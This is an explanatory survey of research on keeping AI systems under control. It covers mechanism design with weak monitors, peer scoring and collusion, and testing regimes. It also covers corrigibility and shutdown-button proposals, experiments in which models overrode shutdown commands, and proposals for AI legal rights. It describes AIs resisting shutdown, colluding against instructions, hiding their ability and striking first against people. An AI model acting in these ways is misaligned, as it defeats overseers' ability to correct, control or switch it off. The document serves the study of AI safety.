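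Oddly, when the average bias is large, less spread in the bias can slightly increase the loss. A training method that always produces a bias of 0.4 leads to a loss of 0.0747, while one that produces 0.3 or 0.5 with equal chances leads to 0.0726. The second does better because the cap restrains the worse version and the human benefits from the better one. Looking inside an existing AI to find out which of the two biases it has would still help, because the human could then choose the cap to match, and the average loss would fall to 0.0687. The paper's definition of interpretability fits the choice between a predictable training method and an unpredictable one better than it fits research on the insides of a finished model.

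### A weak monitor over a strong AI

People who can't follow a strong AI's work may ask a weaker AI that they trust more to supervise it. In the paper's version, this weaker AI, the monitor, doesn't know θ and can't do the job, but it can detect the strong AI's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The human knows the monitor's own bias, which we can suppose is 0.1.

The human chooses how much power to give the monitor. With the least power, the monitor can only approve or reject the strong AI, and rejection leads to a fixed action of 0.5. With more, it can choose which actions to permit. With the most, it sets the strong AI's rewards.

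| Monitor's power | Human's loss, strong AI's bias 0.3 | Human's loss, strong AI unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.09 | 0 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A monitor with the first power approves an AI with a bias of 0.3, because it prefers even this AI to the fixed action. The human then bears the AI's whole bias. A monitor that chooses permissions imposes a cap of 0.9. A monitor that sets rewards fines the AI 0.4 for each unit of action, which moves the AI's preferred choice from θ + 0.3 to θ + 0.1. The monitor prefers that same choice, so the human's loss comes only from the monitor's bias and equals 0.1², or 0.01.

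If the strong AI is unbiased, the order reverses. Approve-or-reject is best because the monitor's extra powers let it spoil good behavior, for instance by forbidding any action below 0.2. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the strong AI is to be biased. If its bias is either 0.3 or zero, approve-or-reject is best when the probability that it is 0.3 is below about 9 percent, permissions are best from there to about 12 percent, and rewards are best above that.

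Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of reward schedules that reduces the human's loss to zero, even if the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the strong AI, and the monitor has to pick one. To stop the monitor from picking a schedule that suits itself, every schedule also rewards one action that is far too high, such as 1.8, and one that is far too low. If the monitor reports the strong AI's bias as 0.2 when it is 0.3, the strong AI aims at θ + 0.1, as the monitor would like. But whenever θ is above 0.9, the strong AI jumps to 1.8. The monitor gains 0.009 from the lie and loses 0.055 from the jumps, so it tells the truth.

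This scheme is ingenious but fragile. In the model, the monitor always knows the strong AI's bias exactly, so nobody ever takes the extreme actions. If an honest monitor mistook a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the human would lose 0.081, almost as much as by not using the AI at all. The scheme also means supervising a powerful system by offering it a reward for a disaster, which few people would want to do.

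### Using AIs to check one another

When nobody can check the truth, a designer may be able to score each AI's report against another's. Suppose two AIs inspect shipments, half of which are faulty. Both see a green light when a shipment is sound, but when it is faulty, one of them, chosen at random, sees red while the other still sees green. The human wants both AIs to approve sound shipments and reject faulty ones, but the AIs prefer to approve everything.

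An AI that sees red knows that the other saw green. One that sees green thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. The designer gives each AI these scores:

| | Other AI reports green | Other AI reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Reports green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports red | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an AI that sees green expects a score of 5/9 for reporting green and 1/3 for reporting red. An AI that sees red expects 1 for reporting red and 7/9 for reporting green. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The mechanism also cancels the pleasure of approving and allows only the action that the two reports call for. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can produce any behavior the AIs are physically capable of, if the designer makes the scores large enough to outweigh any gain from lying.

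The theorem assumes that the designer knows what each type of AI believes about the others, that no two types have the same beliefs, and that there is no limit on rewards. It also shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, a situation in which neither AI gains by changing its behavior alone. The inspectors have another equilibrium, in which one always reports green and the other always reports red, whatever they see, and they reject every shipment. If they agreed to always report green, each would earn 7/9 per shipment instead of an average of 2/3, and every faulty shipment would get through. The agreement would have to be binding, because each could gain by breaking it.

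A looser version of the idea has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu, Carroll and Allen used peer scores to choose training examples for language models, and recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost through earlier training in deception. Their method uses an expert model to predict how one answer bears on another, so its designer needs to know less than the theorem assumes.

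Another scheme makes two AIs compete. Suppose one has a bias of 0.2 and the other of −0.2, and the human designer knows that their biases are always equal and opposite but not how large they are. The designer gives them rewards that depend on the difference between their actions, so that their actions end up a tenth as far apart as their biases. One chooses θ + 0.02 and the other θ − 0.02, which reduces the total loss from 0.08 without the rewards to 0.0008. The designer can infer the biases from the 0.04 gap between the actions, and the rewards already build the right correction into each AI's incentive.

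A steeper schedule brings both actions as close to θ as the designer likes, but it also magnifies errors. At a tenth, a mistake of 0.01 in measuring the gap looks like a difference of 0.1 in bias, and at a hundredth it looks like a difference of 1. The scheme also fails if the biases are unrelated, since the designer can't work out two unknown numbers from one gap. Bergemann and colleagues call the general case an open problem.

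Collusion, which they leave for future work, is a practical worry for both schemes. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked together against their instructions, and no one has reported that they had a formal agreement. Copies of one model may not need one.

### Keeping promises to an AI

All these mechanisms assume that the designer can commit to rules by announcing them and then sticking to them. When bias falls with ability, the promised caps are the ones the designer would choose with full knowledge, so the designer has no reason to change them. But when bias rises with ability, the designer has to promise to ignore a high score, which a company will find hard to do once it discovers that its AI is unusually able. An AI that expects the company to give in has a reason to hide its ability.

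*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how much can depend on commitment. In its model, people can't restrict or punish an AI, only test it and decide whether to use it. But they can erase its memory between tasks and make the tests look like real work. The AI then never knows whether it is being tested, so it has to behave the same way, on average, in tests and in real work.

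Suppose a misaligned AI in real use gains 1 by doing the wrong thing and loses 1 by doing the right thing, and the payoffs for people are the reverse. If it always behaves well, it passes the tests but then works for people at a loss, and if it always behaves badly, nobody uses it. With nine tests, its best plan is to behave well at random 45 percent of the time, which gives it less than a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. This works even if people can't commit in advance.

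Commitment matters when a misaligned AI is worth using. If the AI's gain from the wrong action is 3 instead of 1, it will do the right thing up to 75 percent of the time to be used. At that rate, people gain 0.5 on average. They can get close to this by promising to use only AIs that behave well about three-quarters of the time in a long series of tests. Without the promise, they would use any AI worth more than nothing. The AI can foresee this, so it behaves well only half the time and is worth nothing to them.

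Chen and colleagues prove that testing has no value if the AI keeps its memory and people can't commit. There must be a last possible test, after which any task is real. A misaligned AI can behave perfectly until then, so people have learned nothing by the time they decide whether to use it. Their more hopeful results also assume that no clue appears only in real use.

### Actions that nobody listed

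Carlier and Davidson complained that economists' models nearly always assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent. Bergemann and colleagues partly address this, because their designer doesn't know which actions the AI is capable of. But the designer still has a complete list of the actions that any AI might take. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to fund the work, includes this remaining gap among its open research problems, asking how well a safety mechanism would hold up if the AI could do something its designers had never thought of.

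A designer can partly get round this by forbidding everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions, but only if the prohibition holds. In the model it always does, because no AI will accept a reward of minus infinity. In practice, the prohibition has to be enforced by something like software or a locked door, and an AI that can get past it faces only the penalties people are still able to impose. The unlimited rewards have a similar weakness, because they can't motivate a finished AI that doesn't care about scores.

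People who can't control an AI's rewards may still control the information it receives. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider doctors who know that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients but not which ones. The doctors gain 1 for each patient they treat correctly and lose 1 for each they treat wrongly. They could give an AI another fact about each patient, one that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and ask it how the groups relate to the need for treatment.

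At best, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, nobody else does, and an honest AI says so, for a gain of 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group needs it and nobody else does. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie is consistent with everything the doctors know. They treat the whole of the larger group, where the treatment helps nobody, and lose 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, consulting the AI would be worthwhile as long as the chance of the worst case was below 40 percent.

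The doctors can also limit the damage by choosing a fact that singles out very few people. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the fact separates 1 percent of them from the rest, a lying AI can cause at most 1 percent to be treated wrongly. But an honest AI can help only that 1 percent, so this safeguard, like a cap, gives up some of the benefit to reduce the harm.

### Rules that can change

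The basic model covers a single report followed by a single action, under rules the designer sets once. Bergemann and colleagues' framework allows the "action" to be a whole sequence of steps, but they acknowledge that this makes the best mechanism hard to calculate and doesn't cover a designer who changes the rules after seeing what the AI has done.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the theory to lasting relationships. The AI's aims, abilities and permissions can all change over time, which gives the designer a new way to reward good behavior, by granting more freedom later. Suppose an AI could gain 10 by misbehaving now but would then lose permissions worth 3 a month to it. The threat of losing them gives it a reason to behave only if it otherwise expects to keep them for at least four more months. Tian proves a revelation principle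 for this setting too. He also finds that better monitoring gives a designer more options, but that telling the AI everything the monitoring reveals isn't always wise.

In her newsletter, Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling praises the paper as a foundation but wants to go further. She says that testing an AI and then releasing it is like running a slow feedback loop only once. She would like oversight to work more like a thermostat, which keeps comparing the temperature with a target and correcting the difference. A system that only maximizes a reward has no such target, and nothing corrects it when the reward diverges from people's real aims.

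Her example is the Olympic Peninsula project, in which household devices in more than a hundred homes sent bids to an electricity market that set a new price every few minutes. When demand was too high, the price rose and some devices used less power. Over a year, households on the real-time price saved 27 percent on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15 to 17 percent, while the local power line stayed within a limit that changed over time. Kiesling adds that somebody in such a system has the authority to revise the market's rules when conditions change. By contrast, the designer in Bergemann and colleagues' model has fixed beliefs that nobody can overrule.

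Her point about authority is the stronger part of the case. Each mechanism in the paper is the best one under a particular set of assumptions, so a designer who wrongly assumes that bias falls with ability needs a way to find out that it rises. The electricity market is a less convincing model for AI, because water heaters don't try to deceive a meter and a few minutes of excess demand does little lasting harm. A reader of the newsletter objects that AI agents could leak data or delete a database long before the next price arrived, and proposes adding strict automatic checks on each action alongside the market.

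Revisable rules also make it harder for the designer to commit. An AI has less reason to reveal its aims honestly if the designer may later use the answer against it, so a designer who wants both revisable rules and commitment has to say in advance which rules may change and on what evidence.

The paper also has only one human, with one set of preferences. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study several people who each delegate to their own AI. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road for their passengers. Each car could pick the road its passenger likes best, and both passengers could still end up in the same traffic jam. Incentives that make each AI obey its own principal therefore do not guarantee a good outcome for the principals as a group.

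## Can an AI be given a reason to accept being switched off?

Bergemann and colleagues take an AI's preferences as given and adjust the rewards it receives. Another approach is to design the preferences themselves, so that the AI has no reason to resist being switched off. Its makers could then switch it off and correct a badly specified goal, even if the AI were stronger than they are.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI **corrigible** if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual reasons for an agent to protect itself and its goal. They concentrate on a small part of this problem, an AI with a shutdown button, which should:

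1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it
4. build other machines only if they obey the button too
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

If an AI were penalized for tampering with the shutdown button but still had an incentive to stay on, it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the programmers' definition of tampering didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather find preferences that give the AI no reason to look for ways around the definition.

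### An AI that is unsure what people want

In an **assistance game**, an AI tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats the human's choices as evidence. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), two groups of researchers introduced the idea independently, in 2014 and 2016. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the idea to work out when an AI would leave its off switch alone.

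Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. It estimates a 60 percent chance that she would be glad, which is worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that it would throw away things she treasures, which is worth −20. Clearing the attic without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also tell her the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always chooses correctly, she lets it go ahead when she would be glad and switches it off otherwise, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

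Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting or stopping on its own, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because a strike gives it no information about what the human wants.

But people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly at a rate e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20, or 6 − 14e. The table shows the effect of the robot becoming more confident.

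| Robot's confidence that she would be glad | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | about 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never strictly better |

An AI is sometimes right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might be very confident in its own judgment and treat adults as the car should treat the toddler, so its incentive to accept being switched off could be weakest where people need it most.

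Designers can't solve this by keeping the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what its owner wants can't suggest anything useful. In the model, the AI is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding uncertainty beyond that reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about the owner's wishes only from what she does with the switch. Suppose it could disable the switch and read her diary, which lists everything she values. If it did this before deciding, the result would be worth 6, which is more than 6 − 14e if she ever makes mistakes.

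The robot may also have a reason to resist being switched off when it and its owner know different things. If it notices smoldering wires under the attic floor but can't tell its owner, she may switch it off when it starts tearing up the boards, so it may serve her better by disabling the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases like this and finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer either more or less.

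The most serious objection is that the AI may be uncertain about how to achieve its goal but not about whether the goal is right. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if it does something alarming. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) adds that the off-switch result depends on an AI that is already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. An AI that cares only about the decimals of pi, for example, would have no use for what its owner's choice reveals about the owner's interests.

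### An AI that doesn't mind either way

**Utility indifference** doesn't require the AI to care about people. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before turning. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, taking the detonator would only complicate its plan.

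Soares and colleagues apply this to the shutdown button. Suppose an AI's normal work is worth 10 to it and an orderly shutdown is worth 2. It then has a reason to guard the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 50, the AI has a reason to press the button, or to do something so alarming that people press it. Utility indifference instead pays exact compensation:

compensation = expected value of normal work − expected value of shutdown

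If normal work is worth 10 to the AI and shutdown is worth 2, the compensation for shutdown is 8, so both outcomes are worth 10. If luck raises the value of normal work to 1,000, the compensation rises to 998. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI with these preferences won't give up any value, however small, just to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button.

Until someone presses the shutdown button, an AI that is compensated for any value it loses in a shutdown behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever would press it. It therefore has no reason to keep the shutdown system working. Suppose it is designing automatic cranes, which are worth 100 to it without an emergency stop and 99 with one. It leaves out the stop, even if the cranes would keep swinging dangerously after a shutdown, because the compensation rises to cover any value lost as a result.

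The AI may also have an incentive to get the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss has an expected value of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of normal work becomes 10, and the AI also gets 10 in compensation on tails. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something destructive after every bad outcome to get people to press it.

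Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might remove the incentive to build the arm. The problem with the cranes is harder to fix, because an AI can't both behave exactly as if the button didn't exist and make an effort to keep it working. Armstrong had already warned that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference.

Later researchers have tried other designs. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to change any goal so that the AI acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. The method meets four of the five requirements, and an extension addresses the remaining one, about building other machines. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent maximizing a single running total of reward can't meet all five in every environment.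 One difficulty is that in some environments the agent can rewire its own rewards to more than twice anything the designers offer, while shutdown gives no reward. Nayebi's alternative ranks several values in strict order, so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, and shutting it down in return for useful work. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. The main danger is that it would threaten or manipulate people into switching it off sooner, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that this is not so serious.

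### Thornley's theorems and his way round them

Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem* why it is hard to keep an AI from caring whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an AI is indifferent between a short life in which it makes 20 paperclips and a long one in which it makes 30. If it has complete preferences, one extra paperclip in the long life gives it a reason to stay on, and one fewer gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The designers would have to preserve this indifference through every change in the AI's circumstances.

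Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that expects a better result if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that expects a better result if it is pressed will try to get it pressed. The conditions include transitive preferences, planning by working backwards, and not caring about tampering with the button for its own sake. Another theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. This is awkward for developers, who want AI systems patient enough to carry out long projects.

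*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving the AI incomplete preferences, like those of the job seeker who had no preference between Rome and Oslo even when the salary in Rome changed. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete possible life of the AI, ending in shutdown. The AI can prefer more paperclips to fewer in lives of the same length. But it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips it would make in each, and would choose between them at random.

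One objection to random choice is that the AI might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent AI is never certain when it will be shut down, so in practice it chooses between gambles. In his example, an AI that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
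|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length of life, finds that allowing shutdown is better for both, and allows it. He calls this **neutrality**, meaning that the AI never gives anything up to make a shorter or longer life more likely, just as someone who likes every flavor on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the owner to favor one. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or energy, so a neutral AI would rarely do it.

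A neutral AI can still invest for the future. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today or $3 tomorrow, and will probably still be running tomorrow. Neutrality alone doesn't settle this choice, so Thornley adds conditions that make the AI sum the results for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each one is. Taking the money today earns $1 whether or not the AI is still running tomorrow, for a total of $2. Waiting earns nothing if the AI is shut down before tomorrow and $3 if it isn't, for a total of $3, so the AI waits.

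Thornley discusses several ways a neutral AI might still resist. It might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, so he recommends several ways to switch it off. A harder case is an AI that would take surviving an act of resistance as evidence of its power. If it expects to make 10 paperclips after resisting successfully, resisting is worse in a short life but better in a long one, and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley answers that surviving after a very feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the AI would put almost nothing into resisting. In his example, such an attempt raises its chance of a long life only from 10 to 10.01 percent. This answer is less reassuring for a superintelligence, since even an attempt that uses very few resources might work.

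The proposal also doesn't guarantee that new AIs built by a neutral AI will be neutral. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an AI to build a capable helper is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. A neutral AI also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with an assistance game, in which the AI still has to learn what the human wants.

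### Training an AI to be neutral

Researchers have trained AI systems to have the preferences Thornley describes, but only in very simple settings. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used more advanced learning methods and tested the agents on new grids, none larger than five squares by five. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose whether to run for a shorter or longer time.

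The agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward in each round is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins possible in a life of that length)

Here i is the number of the round, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long life in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while a short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

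On new grids, these agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is a fair coin toss, while ordinary agents scored 0. They also collected 74 percent of the coins available in the life they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for ordinary agents.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* applied the method to two small language models and tested them on 500 new multiple-choice questions. In each question, the model could increase its expected score by giving something up to delay shutdown, as in the paperclip table. After training, the average probability of choosing to do so fell from 62 to 30 percent for a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 percent for a Llama model. Delaying shutdown was the most likely answer to more than half the questions for both models before training, and to almost none afterward.

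These results support Thornley's prediction that training on simple choices would carry over to gambles. But a neutral agent should never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, and these models still put a substantial probability on doing so. The Llama model also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its score in both short and long lives. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model still chose to influence a human overseer far too often after training, although the rate fell from 91 to 47 percent.

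Most rival proposals have even less experimental support. Cullen and colleagues name only two others that anyone has tested experimentally, Hudson's and a 2016 method by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that stops repeated interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the latter method's guarantee covers only particular learning algorithms, and only in the long run.

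### Is the problem as hard as it looks?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would eat something disgusting if he said nothing, but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request would also give an AI evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Anyone predicting a catastrophe must therefore assume that the AI would misunderstand this evidence or hardly care about people at all, and Thorstad thinks that assumption needs a separate argument.

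He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that an AI would ignore such a request. But Thornley intends his proposal as a backstop in case other training fails to make an AI care about people. It is therefore useful even if that failure is unlikely, as long as its drawbacks aren't too great.

Thorstad thinks an AI loses too much usefulness if it is neutral about when it is shut down. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. The loss matters less if people decide how long the AI runs, because they can leave it on while it is useful.

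Experiments give some support to Thorstad's view that clear requests matter. He gives figures from the mathematics experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models and some overrode a shutdown command. Three leading models from 2025 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

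Future systems might respond differently. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's view that training an AI to defer to people could make it lastingly corrigible, because a roughly corrigible AI would help correct its remaining faults. Training could instead produce an AI that pretends to defer in order to protect its own goals, and nobody has shown which is more likely. Fixed shutdown tests may not settle this, because their scenarios can leak into training data. *ShutdownMod* (2026) therefore inserts shutdown requests at different points in records of ordinary tasks, including real work with software developers, so that researchers can keep testing new models on fresh material.

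## Could law, trade or competition restrain a superintelligent AI?

Most people live safely among strangers whose preferences nobody designed, because the law gives those strangers a reason to behave well. Some economists and lawyers think that law, trade and competition could restrain AIs in the same way, even if developers failed to give them good goals or a willingness to be switched off.

The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a blog post in which Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect the locals to need their skills, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect retirees' property. Hanson thinks that if robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, though not at the center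 of events.

Hanson's argument requires robots to need law and to have no easy way to exclude people from its protection. It doesn't require robots to need human labor, since his retirees don't work. Retirees benefit because someone who robs them is a danger to other locals too. But excluding people has often been easy. The slave states of the American South enforced contracts between planters while treating other people as property. Robots could likewise respect one another's property and not ours, and a superintelligence without rivals would have no disputes for a court to settle.

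### When both sides do best to strike first

Current law treats an AI as property, which its owner may delete or retrain at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violence more likely. They consider an AI that has goals partly in conflict with people's and some chance of winning a fight. Its owner has good reason to replace it with a system with better goals. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist and to disable the governments that would take the owner's side.

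In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

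If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

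A legal right not to be deleted could solve the problem, but only with some payoffs. Suppose the law makes people treat a working AI well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying them, while they get 3,500 from its work. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide. The AI must get more than 1,000 of that to obey, so people would get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

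Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. A court could enforce a sale of computing time, but not an AI's promise not to overthrow humanity, because if the AI succeeded, no court would be left to punish it.

Each deal in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but 1,667 deals give each side 5,001. This raises the payoffs in the bottom right cell of the table from 3,000 to more than 5,000, so neither side can gain by attacking a partner that is willing to trade.

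The result holds only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if each side values the next deal at a fraction δ of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.999 that is 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will raise it to 5,000. Trade is the better choice only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that means discounting the future by less than about 20 percent a year, which a patient AI could easily do. With one deal a year, the discount must be below 0.06 percent a year.

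In the model, an attack also cancels everything the attacker has already earned from trade. A real AI could keep its earnings and attack afterwards, so it would compare what it would gain by attacking with the value of future trade. Peace would last only if trade remained the better choice as the AI grew stronger.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, both sides may attack out of fear. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trying to trade, so it fights. The more valuable the trade, the less confidence each side needs in the other:

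| Value of lasting trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 17% |

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them safely, would build this confidence because people would be giving something up. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a superintelligence might be able to do without human labor more easily than any of these groups could do without the others' labor.

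### When the AI can do every job better

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Economists say the accountant has a **comparative advantage** in tax returns.

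An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers for the same reason. Hiring them makes sense if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for energy to produce food and heat their homes, and the AI can do the maintenance itself using less energy than they need. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do best to seize the power supply and let people starve.

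Comparative advantage is also a weaker protection than it sounds. It implies that the lawyer gains more by hiring the accountant than by doing the accounting, but it doesn't rule out that the lawyer would gain even more by taking the accountant's house. Horses could still pull carts after farmers bought tractors, but most farmers stopped keeping horses because the pasture had better uses.

People with no labor to sell might still be able to ensure that a war would destroy much of what an AI stood to win. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the original total to each side, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI were 99 percent sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, fighting would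 be worth about 98 percent to it, and people could hold out for at most 2 percent. In a sufficiently rich world, that might be plenty, and the retirees Hanson describes would presumably accept it.

Deterrence could restrain an AI that doesn't need workers or courts, but only if people keep the ability to do damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. A superintelligence would have strong reason to disable the system first, and a false alarm could do great harm. They concede that if an AI could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade, people would die whether or not they had granted it rights.

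### What rights would cost

Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to have such interests or whether a being must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Salib and Goldstein think their proposal to give AIs rights avoids the question, because the rights are meant to protect humans and would do so as long as AIs respond to incentives.

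A court that awards damages to an AI would still have to decide what counts as harm to it, and whether a thousand copies are one owner or a thousand. A system whose aims change from one conversation to the next might not respond to long-term incentives, and it might also bargain badly. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order. They compare such systems to children, who can usually cancel their contracts under the law.

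A more serious drawback is that the rights could protect an AI from correction. If an AI can sue anyone who deliberately destroys it, its makers can no longer freely switch it off when they discover a fault in its goal. Corrigibility researchers are trying to preserve that freedom. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would set the rights aside if an AI did something frightening enough. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would do nothing frightening until it was too late to stop it.

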